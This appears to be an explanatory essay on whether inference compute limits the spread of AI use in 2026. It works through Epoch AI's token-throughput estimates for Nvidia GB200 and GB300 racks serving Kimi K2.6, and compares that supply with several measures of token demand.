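# Inference capacity as a limit on who can use advanced AI

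## Training compute, inference compute and what it means to be the bottleneck

Developers of large AI models need computing power, or compute, both to make a model and to run it. The last step in making a model is training, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal parameters until it performs well on its data. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference, or serving. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and each token takes some computation. Inference capacity is the number of tokens per second that the available chips can deliver for a given model, request length and speed. Until recently, researchers and governments worried mostly about who could afford training. In 2026, demand for inference strained supply and companies limited how much paying customers could use their models, which raised the question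 of whether inference capacity now limits who can use capable AI.

### Research against serving

People often divide compute into training and inference, but making a model takes more than the final training run that produces the released version. Developers first run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data, and train whole models that they never release. R&D compute covers all of this work, including the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) finds this to be true of all three companies it could examine: OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

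Some R&D compute also goes to running models. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, and it generates vast numbers of answers in the process. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes this inference during training from inference at deployment, which is the only kind that serves people outside the company.

Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who cofounded the research group Epoch AI, therefore prefers the terms "R&D compute" and "serving compute". In an interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, he said companies constantly trade one against the other. They can do this because the same chips can do either job. According to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), the company was training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data centre when it agreed to rent Anthropic, the developer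 of Claude, capacity there and at a sister site for $1.25 billion a month.

AI companies divide their compute between serving customers, which brings in money now, and research, which may bring in more later or keep them from falling behind. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against $11.6 billion of revenue. Anthropic's suppliers also have to choose how to use their compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic as well as supplying it, and Anthropic warned investors that they might put their own needs first.

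Demand for serving peaks when customers are awake, whereas training runs around the clock. A developer can lend its serving chips to researchers at night, but at midday it has to decide whose work waits. If it limits customers' usage at midday while experiments keep running, the shortage comes partly from how it has divided its chips, and a new data centre will help those customers only if the developer uses it for serving.

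### Why demand for inference multiplies

A training run costs the same whether a thousand people or a billion use the model. Inference costs grow with every request, roughly in proportion to the number of users times the tokens each one uses times the compute per token. In Heim's example, ten times as many people use AI, each ten times as heavily, and the compute needed rises nearly a hundredfold. Ordinary software is different because a heavy user of an office suite costs the vendor little more than a light one.

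*GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (Azhar, Candelon and colleagues, 2024) compares the computation needed to train Gemini Ultra, then among the most expensive models ever trained, with the computation needed to run it. If 100 million people each used the model once a day for a task like drafting a short article, at about 5 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per use, then after 100 days they would have used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about as many as the training took.

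Both factors that describe use per person have since had reason to grow. Agents, models that work through many steps with tools, usually read long inputs at each step, so one person with an agent can consume what many people would by chatting. Models can also spend more compute "thinking" before they answer. Ord points out that this limits how widely a new model can be used, because if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the chips that a developer frees up when training ends can handle only 1% as many tasks.

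### What policymakers and forecasters expected

Governments built rules around training compute because it let them identify the few models that might be dangerous. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one at 10²⁶. Ord objects that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if its user multiplied the inference compute by ten thousand.

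Forecasters had grounds to think that chips for serving would be plentiful. Azhar and colleagues, writing for the BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's think tank, deliberately made aggressive assumptions about demand and moderate ones about supply. They assumed that by 2028, 30% of the world's large businesses and 20% of its small and medium ones would be making substantial use of generative AI. Each employee at these businesses would have an agent, which would use 500,000 tokens a day in 2025 and about 2 million by 2028. Consumers would add about 15% to the demand from institutions. Even so, they projected that generative AI inference would take up only about 34% of the AI computing power in data centres in 2028, and they advised businesses to prepare for cheap compute instead of scarcity.

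The BCG forecast looks less comfortable once research is taken into account, because it counts every advanced AI chip in use as available for inference. Heim cites reports that R&D takes something like 60% of developers' compute. If that share held for all chips, the forecast demand of 34% of the total would be 85% of what remained for serving. The paper's rounded totals, about 2 × 10³⁰ operations of demand against 4 × 10³⁰ of supply, put demand nearer to half of supply, which would be more than the remainder. The paper also describes its estimates for agents, which make up most of the demand in its model, as the least certain. By May 2026, the token-supply model in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) pointed to a shortage in the near future, particularly for agents. The BCG forecast runs to 2028 and could still prove correct. It does allow that something other than chips might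 run out, most likely energy.

### What it means for an input to bind

Diffusion means how many people and organisations can use capable models, and how heavily. An input is the binding constraint on diffusion if more of it would increase AI use, while more of the other inputs would not. An input can be necessary, expensive and much discussed without being the binding constraint.

AI chip manufacturing offers an example of a bottleneck. A chip needs advanced logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and a packaging process that joins them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of the memory and the packaging, but only about 12% of the advanced logic. Another logic factory would have added few AI chips that year.

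A calculator on a Stanford course site uses the growth rate of the slowest-growing input, among chips, memory, energy and networking, as the growth rate of compute supply. This works only once that input has no spare capacity. For example, the calculator has energy capacity growing at 15% a year, but that doesn't limit compute supply while plenty of energy capacity is idle.

Besides chips, power and money can also limit inference capacity. The investor Tom Tunguz quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying in October 2025 that he might have chips in inventory that he could not plug in because too few buildings were ready for them. In that situation, more chips would not produce more tokens. Nick Patience noted in November 2026 that Anthropic's contracts with the cloud company Nscale, worth up to $44.6 billion, depended on financing that had yet to be found.

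Skills, law and trust can limit use even when inference capacity does not. A hospital with a generous budget and an uncapped account might still hardly use the model because no one on the staff knows how to fit it into the work, a rule requires a doctor to do the task, or the doctors do not believe the output. In 2018, when compute was affordable and widely available according to Azhar and colleagues, fewer than 4% of small and medium US businesses used AI to produce goods and services, and only 26% of the very largest did. The AI of 2018 was far less useful, so those figures prove little about today, but they show that cheap compute does not bring adoption by itself. The bottleneck can also differ between groups at the same moment, so a programmer who hits a usage cap can be short of inference capacity while the hospital has more than it uses.

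### Signs that capacity binds, and what else could cause them

Development economists have the same problem when they ask what is holding back a poor country. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) sets out a method, and *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) applies four tests from that work to workers' skills. If an input is the bottleneck, its price should be high, output should rise when more of it becomes available, firms should be going to some expense to get around the shortage, and firms that need a lot of it should do worse than firms that need little.

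Santos and Hani add two cautions that carry over to AI. First, scarcity is relative, so nobody can identify one input as the bottleneck without examining the others. Second, a posted price is a poor measure of what buyers would pay when supply is rationed. In a country with blackouts, for example, the official electricity tariff doesn't show what a factory would pay for reliable power. Similarly, the price of a $20 AI subscription with a usage cap doesn't show what subscribers would pay for more usage.

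Caps on paying customers are the most visible sign of a shortage of inference compute, though flat-rate pricing could also explain many of them. Patience reports a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Heim observes that a subscriber who uses a model ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much, so even a company with idle chips would have reason to cap its heaviest subscribers. Flat fees are a harder explanation to support when caps tighten at peak hours or apply to customers who pay by the token. The higher figure for Claude may also mean that Anthropic bought too little capacity, since AI developers often have to buy it before they know what demand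 will be, a problem that Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes.

Chip rents are market prices, and their rise suggests that chips were scarce. By April 2026 the rent of an H100, an Nvidia chip launched in 2022, had climbed around 30% since November, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, although old chips normally lose value as better ones appear. But developers rent chips for experiments as well as for serving, and a surge in research would raise rents too. The measurements are also rough. In mid-October an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That gap is about as large as the rise The Economist reported, so switching between the measures partway through a series can create a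 false trend or hide a real one.

Sold-out capacity is weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems, because buyers who fear a shortage book early and book more than they need. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in April that access to the company's Trainium2 chips had nearly sold out and that customers had already reserved a significant part of Trainium4, which is due in 2027 and so isn't in use yet. The three big makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold most of their 2026 supply. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguished capacity under contract from capacity that has power, permits and a connection. It would help to know how heavily existing chips are used. A buyer paying extra for immediate compute is stronger evidence than a reservation. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion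 in one quarter on more expensive short-term compute, which it buys when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, though some of that demand may have come from its own researchers.

A jump in use when new capacity arrives would be the most direct evidence that capacity is a binding constraint. Executives say they would see one. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* quotes Amazon blaming capacity constraints for limiting its growth, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, saying that the company passes up opportunities for lack of processing power. Companies raising money for data centres have an interest in saying this. The jump itself is hard to identify because prices and models change at the same time as capacity. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid use of large models, measured in tokens, rose 79% from October to November 2026,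 while the average price fell 39% and spending rose only 8%. Cheaper tokens, or a shift towards cheaper models, could explain the rise in use even if no chips were added.

Anthropic's growth over the summer is a rough test of whether capacity was its only constraint. The capacity it rents from SpaceX ramped up in May and June, so if nothing else had been holding the company back, revenue growth should have sped up in the third quarter, but it slowed to 45% over the three months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals', and mentions claims that seasonal effects also contributed. However, revenue is a poor measure of token use, and much of the new capacity may have gone to research, which would have left little of it for customers.

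## Estimating how many tokens the world's AI chips can serve

Nobody publishes a count of the tokens that the world's chips could produce, so researchers have to estimate it from the chips' specifications. In a May 2026 article, Epoch AI calculated how many output tokens per second Nvidia's then-newest chips could deliver if they all served one model around the clock. Its estimates range from 20 billion down to 500 million, depending only on how much text the model has to read before it writes. Most of the steps can be repeated with a calculator, and doing so reveals a few arithmetic errors, none large enough to change the overall picture.

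### The model and the racks

The model is Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In May, Epoch AI's capabilities index ranked it as the most capable open-weight model, one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Developers of closed models publish too little about their designs for outsiders to do the same calculation. Kimi K2.6 has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them to process each token, because it sends each token to only a few specialised parts called experts.

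The chips are Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, in racks that link 72 of them closely enough to work as one machine. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, or 3.4 million chips. A GB200 rack can do 720 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Its memory holds 13.4 terabytes and can move 576 terabytes a second to and from the processing units. A GB300 rack has 50% more computing speed and memory, but moves data no faster.

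Epoch AI assumes that every request produces 1,000 output tokens. It sets the input at 8,000 tokens for general use, and at 25,000 or 128,000 for agents. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, requests averaged about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, and coding-agent requests averaged around 25,000 input tokens. Epoch AI also requires that each user get at least 35 tokens per second, about the speed of Moonshot's own service.

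### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole input in parallel. For each token, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it will use to process later tokens, and stores them in the KV cache. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires running the full model and rereading the entire cache, which then grows by one entry.

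Different parts of the chip limit prefill and decode. The chip stores the model's weights in memory and must move them to its processing units to use them. During prefill, the chip uses each weight it loads on thousands of input tokens, so the processing units are the bottleneck. During decode, it uses each weight it loads for only one token per user, so the processing units are idle most of the time while weights load.

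*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters running on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. Reading the model's 14 gigabytes of weights from memory at 2,039 gigabytes per second takes about 7 milliseconds. Each output token takes at least that long, so a single user can get at most about 145 tokens per second. The chip's arithmetic units could handle about 22,000 tokens per second.

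Operators close that gap by batching, which means decoding for many users in the same step. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares reading the shared weights to one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders. Each user's KV cache is different, so it has to be read separately. As the batch grows, the time spent reading weights shrinks to almost nothing per user, but the time spent reading each user's cache stays the same.

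### How long one batch takes

Epoch AI assumes that each stage takes as long as the slower of its two jobs, computing and moving data:

time = the larger of compute time and data-movement time

This is reasonable because one of the two is usually much longer, and because a chip can load the weights for the next layer while it computes the current one. The roofline model uses the same idea. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in this model, a chip's speed is the lower of its peak arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth times the number of operations it does per byte fetched. A GB200 rack has to do about 1,250 operations per byte fetched to keep its 4-bit arithmetic units busy.

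Take a batch of B users, each with 8,000 input tokens. In prefill, each token needs one multiplication and one addition per active weight, or 64 billion operations, so the 8,000 tokens take a GB200 rack 0.71 ms per user. Attention, the step in which a token draws on earlier ones, adds this many operations per token:

2 × (key length + value length) × context length × heads × layers

The key and value lengths are 128 each. Epoch AI's article omits the numbers of attention heads and layers, but Moonshot's public configuration for the Kimi K2 family lists 64 heads in each of 61 layers. The rack computes attention in 8-bit numbers, at half the speed. If every token attended to all 8,000 tokens, attention would take 0.36 ms per user, but each token attends only to what comes before it, so the true figure is about half that. Prefill compute therefore takes 0.9 to 1.1 ms per user, which Epoch AI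 rounds to 1.

Moving the data takes much less time. At 4 bits each, the trillion weights fill 500 gigabytes, which the rack can read in 0.87 ms however many users there are. Writing each user's KV cache, about 280 megabytes, adds 0.0005 ms.

In decode, the rack reads those 500 gigabytes again for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 868 ms in total. It also reads each user's cache 1,000 times, which takes about 0.5 ms per user for the whole answer. This assumes an average context of 8,500 tokens, which is the input plus half the output. That calculation follows Epoch AI's newsletter version; the formula on the website would give 4,500.

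Decode compute takes about 0.3 ms per user. The article describes this as the time for each step, but the number fits only if it covers all 1,000 steps. About two thirds of that time goes to attention, which takes more compute here than in prefill because of how Kimi compresses its cache. The model stores one short list of numbers per layer instead of full keys and values for every head, and does attention directly on that list. This takes three or four times as much arithmetic but greatly reduces memory traffic. Kimi's cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with fewer than half as many parameters, needs 500 kilobytes according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026).

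| Stage, on one GB200 rack | Compute time (ms) | Data-movement time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 input tokens | 1B | 0.9 + 0.0005B |
| Decode, 1,000 output tokens | 0.3B | 868 + 0.5B |
| Total | 1.3B (published as 1.5B) | 869 + 0.5B |

Compute takes longer in prefill and data movement takes longer in decode, whatever the size of the batch. So if a rack finished one stage before it began the other, half of its abilities would always be idle. Operators avoid this with chunked prefill: while the rack is decoding for one batch, it uses its spare arithmetic to read the next batch's input, a piece at a time. The time for a full cycle is then the larger of the two totals. In Epoch AI's published version:

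cycle time = the larger of 869 + 0.5B ms and 1.5B ms

tokens per second = 1,000 × B ÷ cycle time

The two expressions are equal at 869 users. The rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second with 100 users and 667,000 with 869. Beyond that, adding users doesn't increase the total. With twice as many users, each cycle takes twice as long, so everyone's answer arrives at half the speed.

The 1.5B in this formula includes 0.5B for decode compute, although the article had just derived 0.3B. This is probably a slip, since 0.5B is the figure for cache reads. With 0.3B, the crossover moves to nearly 1,100 users and the ceiling rises 15%, to about 770,000 tokens per second.

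Real systems show the same trade-off between total output and individual speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports tests of Nvidia's next generation of racks, Vera Rubin, which the industry body MLCommons published in November. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens per second. With 1,536 requests, total output was 61 times higher, but each user got 32 tokens per second and one request in ten took more than nine seconds to produce its first token. Any estimate of capacity therefore depends on the speed that users will accept.

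Many data centres run prefill and decode on separate machines, which *HyPAIC* (2026) describes as common practice, whereas Epoch AI's model overlaps the two stages. Separating them wastes capacity in theory, because a machine that only decodes leaves some of its computing power unused, but it stops long inputs from delaying other users' answers. Nexithon Technologies cites a system called TaiChi, which combines both approaches and completed up to 40% more requests within their time limits than the best system using either alone.

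### Guessing several tokens ahead

Epoch AI adds one more technique, speculative decoding, in which a small, fast draft model predicts the next several tokens and the main model checks them all in one step. Each correct prediction saves the main model a step, including a read of all the weights and caches. The best current methods make decoding about three times as fast at a given batch size, but overall throughput rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2 because prefill doesn't speed up. Once arithmetic is the bottleneck, the technique doesn't raise throughput, since the main model still has to do the computation for every token it checks. It does let a rack reach its maximum throughput with fewer users, each of whom gets faster answers.

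Epoch AI's article puts a GB200 rack, with everything included, at 610,000 tokens per second in one place and 640,000 in another. It seems to have used the lower figure. If a GB300 rack is 50% faster, 27,000 GB200 racks at 610,000 and 21,000 GB300 racks at 915,000 add up to about 36 billion tokens per second, the article's total.

### Fitting the model to real runs

No chip reaches its advertised speed, and the calculation so far leaves out the time that chips spend communicating with one another. Epoch AI corrected for this with data from InferenceX, a public benchmark run by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes the benchmark as independent and vendor neutral. For each of 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture, Epoch AI compared its predictions of how long a user would wait for the first token and how long each later token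 would take with the measured times.

It then adjusted three numbers to minimize the typical error. A varied set of runs makes it possible to estimate each one separately, because they matter under different conditions. Compute efficiency, which affects runs limited by arithmetic, came out at 65% of the advertised speed. Bandwidth efficiency, which affects runs limited by data movement, came out at 30%. That is low, but it also covers communication between chips, which the model does not represent separately. The fixed delay per step, which matters most in small batches, came out at 5 ms.

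These corrections lower a GB200 rack's throughput to 400,000 tokens per second. That is almost exactly 65% of 610,000, so the result for short inputs depends nearly entirely on compute efficiency. The other two corrections change how many users it takes to reach the ceiling. With them, and without speculative decoding, the published cycle formula gives a crossover of roughly 12,000 users, each getting about 35 tokens per second, right at the minimum. If speculative decoding cuts the number of steps to a third, about 1,500 users are enough, and each gets nearly 300 tokens per second.

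Before correction, Epoch AI's model overestimated speeds by a factor of five on average, though by less in the runs with the highest throughput. The largest of those runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the rack figure that the estimate depends on is an extrapolation. That figure also rests on the assumption that arithmetic limits throughput at large batch sizes. *SLIM* (2026) notes that several studies instead attribute the plateau in throughput to cache traffic, and that its causes remain poorly understood. If those studies are right, faster memory would increase capacity more than the model implies.

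The corrected model gives these totals for all 48,000 racks. The last column divides each total by the minimum speed of 35 tokens per second to show how many answers the racks could write at once.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Answers in progress at minimum speed |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

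The totals are rounded. For the shortest inputs, 400,000 tokens per second for each GB200 rack and 600,000 for each GB300 rack would give a total of 23 billion tokens per second.

### Why long inputs cut capacity fortyfold

Going from 8,000 input tokens to 128,000 reduces output from 20 billion tokens per second to 500 million. Most of that drop comes from the model having to read 16 times as much text for every answer. Even if each input token took no more chip time than before, the racks could produce only about a sixteenth as many output tokens.

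The remaining factor of about 2.5 comes from attention. Each token attends to all the tokens before it, so an input 16 times as long has 16 times as many tokens, each attending to 16 times as much text, and attention work in prefill rises 256-fold. *SweetSpot* (2026) describes the same pattern, with work growing as the square of the input length in prefill but only in proportion to it for each token in decode. At 8,000 tokens, attention in prefill takes around 0.2 ms per user, compared with 0.7 ms for the weights. At 128,000 tokens, it takes about 45 ms, compared with 11 ms for the weights. Including decode, compute time per request rises about fiftyfold, from 1.2 ms to 60 ms, which is close to the published drop given how heavily both figures are rounded.

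The loss looks much smaller if input tokens are also counted. The racks would process about 180 billion input and output tokens per second with short inputs and 65 billion with long ones. Agents therefore appear to need less computing capacity when all tokens are counted than when only output tokens are, so anyone comparing supply with demand has to know which count is being used.

Longer inputs also make arithmetic the bottleneck with fewer users. Epoch AI says that at 25,000 input tokens the crossover drops from 869 users to 130. Recalculating with its simplified formulas gives about 180 to 280 users, depending on how one counts the context, which is higher than 130 but still below 869.

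### Agents reread the same text

Epoch AI treats each request as new, so its 128,000-token case assumes that the racks process the whole input from scratch every time. Agents rarely send entirely new inputs. A coding agent opens a file, makes a change, runs a test and reads the result, and at each step it sends the model the entire history so far plus a little new text. If the operator has kept the KV cache from the previous step, the model has to process only the new text.

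Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, measured how much difference this makes. The three, who are among the SemiAnalysis researchers behind InferenceX, now call tests with a fixed input length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, "an inaccurate way to measure workloads". Epoch AI's standard request copies tests of this kind. For the new benchmark, they recorded 393 of their firm's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replayed them on different chips. In runs with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens, and one in ten had more than 272,000. More than 95% of the input could be read from cache.

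This makes the figure of 500 million look too low for agents. If 95% of a 128,000-token input is already in the cache, Epoch AI's formulas give about 8 ms of compute per request instead of 60. Data movement becomes the tighter limit, because the rack still has to reread the whole cache for every token it writes. With the measured efficiencies, capacity would be about 3.5 times higher without speculative decoding and perhaps 7 times higher with it, or very roughly 2 to 4 billion output tokens per second. But the answers in the SemiAnalysis sessions were short, with a median of 413 tokens, so the work of reading the input is spread over fewer output tokens, which offsets some of the gain.

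The saving also depends on having enough memory to store the caches. On Kimi K2.6, the cache for one 128,000-token session takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, even while the agent waits for a test to finish. Quilici and colleagues compared servers built with Nvidia's B200 chips and its B300 chips, which have 50% more memory. The B300 server had 91% of the input cached in its chips' own memory while handling 384 sessions. The B200 server handled about half as many sessions, but had only 73% cached there and had to fetch nearly 20% from slower memory.

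When a server runs out of memory for caches, it has to process the same text again. Nexithon Technologies reports a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius, in which a server with eight B300 chips handled 512 coding sessions at once. When the server used only the chips' own memory, 60% of its prefill work was on text it had already processed earlier in the session. Adding a shared storage tier for caches multiplied output by 3.7. WEKA sells that kind of storage, so it had an incentive to pick a case where storage helps, but the same chips still differed almost fourfold in capacity because of equipment that Epoch AI's model leaves out.

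Epoch AI has since changed its method. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by arithmetic speed. On its index, according to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 scores roughly 25 times as high as an H100 for agents' work, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack also scores 1.9 times as high as a B300 in an eight-chip server, even though the two use the same generation of silicon. The total arithmetic speed of the world's chips is therefore a poor guide to how many agents they can run.

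### Other chips, other models and other work

The racks in the estimate held about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Dividing 20 billion by 0.4 gives 50 billion tokens per second for all chips, but that is probably too high, since older chips tend to serve large models less well than their arithmetic speed suggests. Some newer designs could do better. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that chips such as Groq's move data at 150 terabytes a second through memory built into the chip, compared with 8 for each chip in a GB200 rack. Nvidia is also replacing these racks with faster ones. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports the company's own measurement that Vera Rubin racks do up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as GB300 racks. That figure is a maximum, and gains in ordinary use could be much smaller,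 but any estimate based on the chips of 2025 will soon be out of date.

The choice of model probably matters even more. Epoch AI guessed from prices that Kimi K2.6 was significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the leading model in its comparison at the time. Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and by November the record was 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Quilici and colleagues believe that Anthropic's largest models are in the same range as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and doesn't fit on a single server of B200 chips. The same racks would produce fewer tokens from a model that large. Smaller models raise the estimate. A later Epoch AI report gave an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models (summarised in Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch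 Brief*).

The estimate also assumes that every rack serves tokens all the time, although some were surely not yet plugged in and many were busy with R&D. If the 60% R&D share that Heim cites applied to all of them, 20 billion tokens per second would fall to 8 billion, and 500 million to 200 million. That share may not hold outside the AI developers, however, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI. Much of it belongs to companies with other uses for it, which would have to give up those uses or rent out the chips before the capacity could reach users of the best models.

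## Comparing the supply of tokens with demand

Whether the world's chips can produce enough tokens depends on how many tokens people want, and nobody measures that directly. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared its supply estimates with three rough proxies for demand. Two count the tokens that companies served. The third estimates how many tokens software engineers would use if they all used AI as heavily as staff at Apple and Meta. The highest of the three figures is about thirty times the lowest.

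### Three measures of demand

Google said it was serving 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its platforms, which very likely includes input tokens. If there are eight input tokens for every output token, Google was generating about 130 million output tokens per second. Epoch AI thinks Google probably produces more tokens than anyone else because of its search summaries, but the figure covers only one company.

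The research firm Exponential View estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. That is about 5 billion per second, four times Google's traffic. At the same ratio of input to output, roughly 560 million of those are output tokens.

Both counts give equal weight to a token in a search summary and a token from the largest coding model, although the coding token may take many times as much chip time. They also leave out requests that providers refused and requests that users never sent because of usage caps. During a shortage, counts of served tokens would therefore reflect supply and understate demand.

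The calculation for software engineers starts from reports that some at Apple may use up to $300 of tokens a day. At the prices Anthropic charged developers for Claude Opus 4.7, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens and the input they require. At Kimi K2.6's prices, it buys 25 million. Both figures are based on 25 input tokens for each output token, with 80% of the input billed at the discounted price for cached text. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per employee per day.

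There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, though estimates range from 20 to 50 million. In a mid-2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, 47% of developers used AI daily. That share of 30 million is about 14 million people. If each of them used 1 million to 25 million output tokens a day, together they would need 160 million to 4 billion tokens per second. Epoch AI rounds the lower figure up to 200 million.

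The upper figure is far more than people were buying. Fourteen million engineers spending $300 every day would spend about $1.5 trillion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue in May was a little over $47 billion and OpenAI's in February was a little over $25 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). With 25 input tokens for each output token, 4 billion output tokens per second means about 100 billion tokens per second in total, or 20 times Exponential View's estimate of world usage. Even the lower figure would take up most of the world's traffic. The calculation is therefore better read as an estimate of potential demand if employers everywhere paid for AI as generously as Apple and Meta do. It also leaves out everyone who isn't a software engineer.

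These figures need updating from late May to early December. Google's count and Exponential View's had both been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, each would have risen about 3.4-fold, to 4 billion tokens per second for Google and 17 billion for the world. Other data from the autumn is consistent with growth at least that fast. Tenfold a year is 21% a month, and EconoTimes reported that paid use rose 79% from October to November. An October analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. That pace cannot last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold rise in a year.

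For the engineers, the most outdated input is probably the share who used AI daily, 47%. The last column below assumes that all 30 million now use it daily, but leaves the amount each person uses unchanged.

| Measure | Output tokens per second, May 2026 | Projection for early December 2026 | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's traffic | 130 million | 450 million | Every other provider |
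| All providers (Exponential View) | 560 million | 1.9 billion | Refused requests; size of the models |
| Engineers at Meta's average | 160 million | 350 million | Other workers |
| Engineers at Apple's limit | 4 billion | 9 billion | Other workers; whether employers would pay |

### When demand would overtake supply

Epoch AI expects the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year. The total arithmetic speed of the world's chips has been growing at that rate and their memory bandwidth at 4.1-fold, and in the long run the slower of the two sets the pace. If demand grows tenfold a year, the ratio of supply to demand shrinks by a factor of 10/3.4, or about 2.9, every year. The time until they meet is then

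years until crossing = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)

For short requests of 8,000 input tokens, the estimated supply was 20 billion output tokens per second. Exponential View's total for demand converts to 560 million output tokens per second. Supply is therefore 36 times demand, and the surplus lasts about 3.3 years, until the autumn of 2029.

For agents with 25,000 input tokens per request, supply was 6 billion tokens, only 1.5 times the 4 billion that engineers would use at Apple's limit. If engineers everywhere had had Apple's budget, the surplus would have lasted less than five months, running out in October 2026.

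For agents with 128,000 input tokens, supply was 500 million output tokens per second. The demand figure of 4 billion, eight times as much, is too high for this comparison because it is based on inputs of 25,000 tokens. If engineers processed the same total number of tokens in longer requests, they would use only about 800 million output tokens per second. That still exceeds supply, but the cache reuse that SemiAnalysis measured could make capacity several times higher. Whether capacity for long-input work was short in May therefore depends on how well operators store and reuse caches.

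A factor of two in either supply or demand moves the date when demand overtakes supply by about eight months. The supply figures are for the end of 2025. Five months of growth would have raised them by two thirds by May, which makes the date about six months later in each case. If 60% of the chips were busy with research, as reports suggest for AI developers, the date would be ten months earlier.

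The growth rates matter even more, and recent estimates of them differ. In November, Epoch AI found that the total computing capacity of AI chips had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6-fold, helped by better memory and faster links between chips. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total can't grow faster than the additions for long, so 3.4-fold growth in raw computing power would require the additions to grow faster again.

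| Yearly growth in demand | Yearly growth in supply | How long a 36-fold surplus lasts | How long a 1.5-fold surplus lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.6× | 2.7 years | 4 months |
| 10× | 3.4× | 3.3 years | 5 months |
| 10× | 4.6× | 4.6 years | 6 months |
| 5× | 3.4× | 9 years | 13 months |
| 5× | 4.6× | 43 years | 5 years |

The fivefold rows are included because the tenfold figure probably overstates growth at a constant price. Providers cut prices while the number of tokens they served grew tenfold. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o launched at between a quarter and a sixth of GPT-4's price, according to Epoch AI. Some of the growth came from customers responding to lower prices, and nobody has worked out how much.

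### What holds supply back

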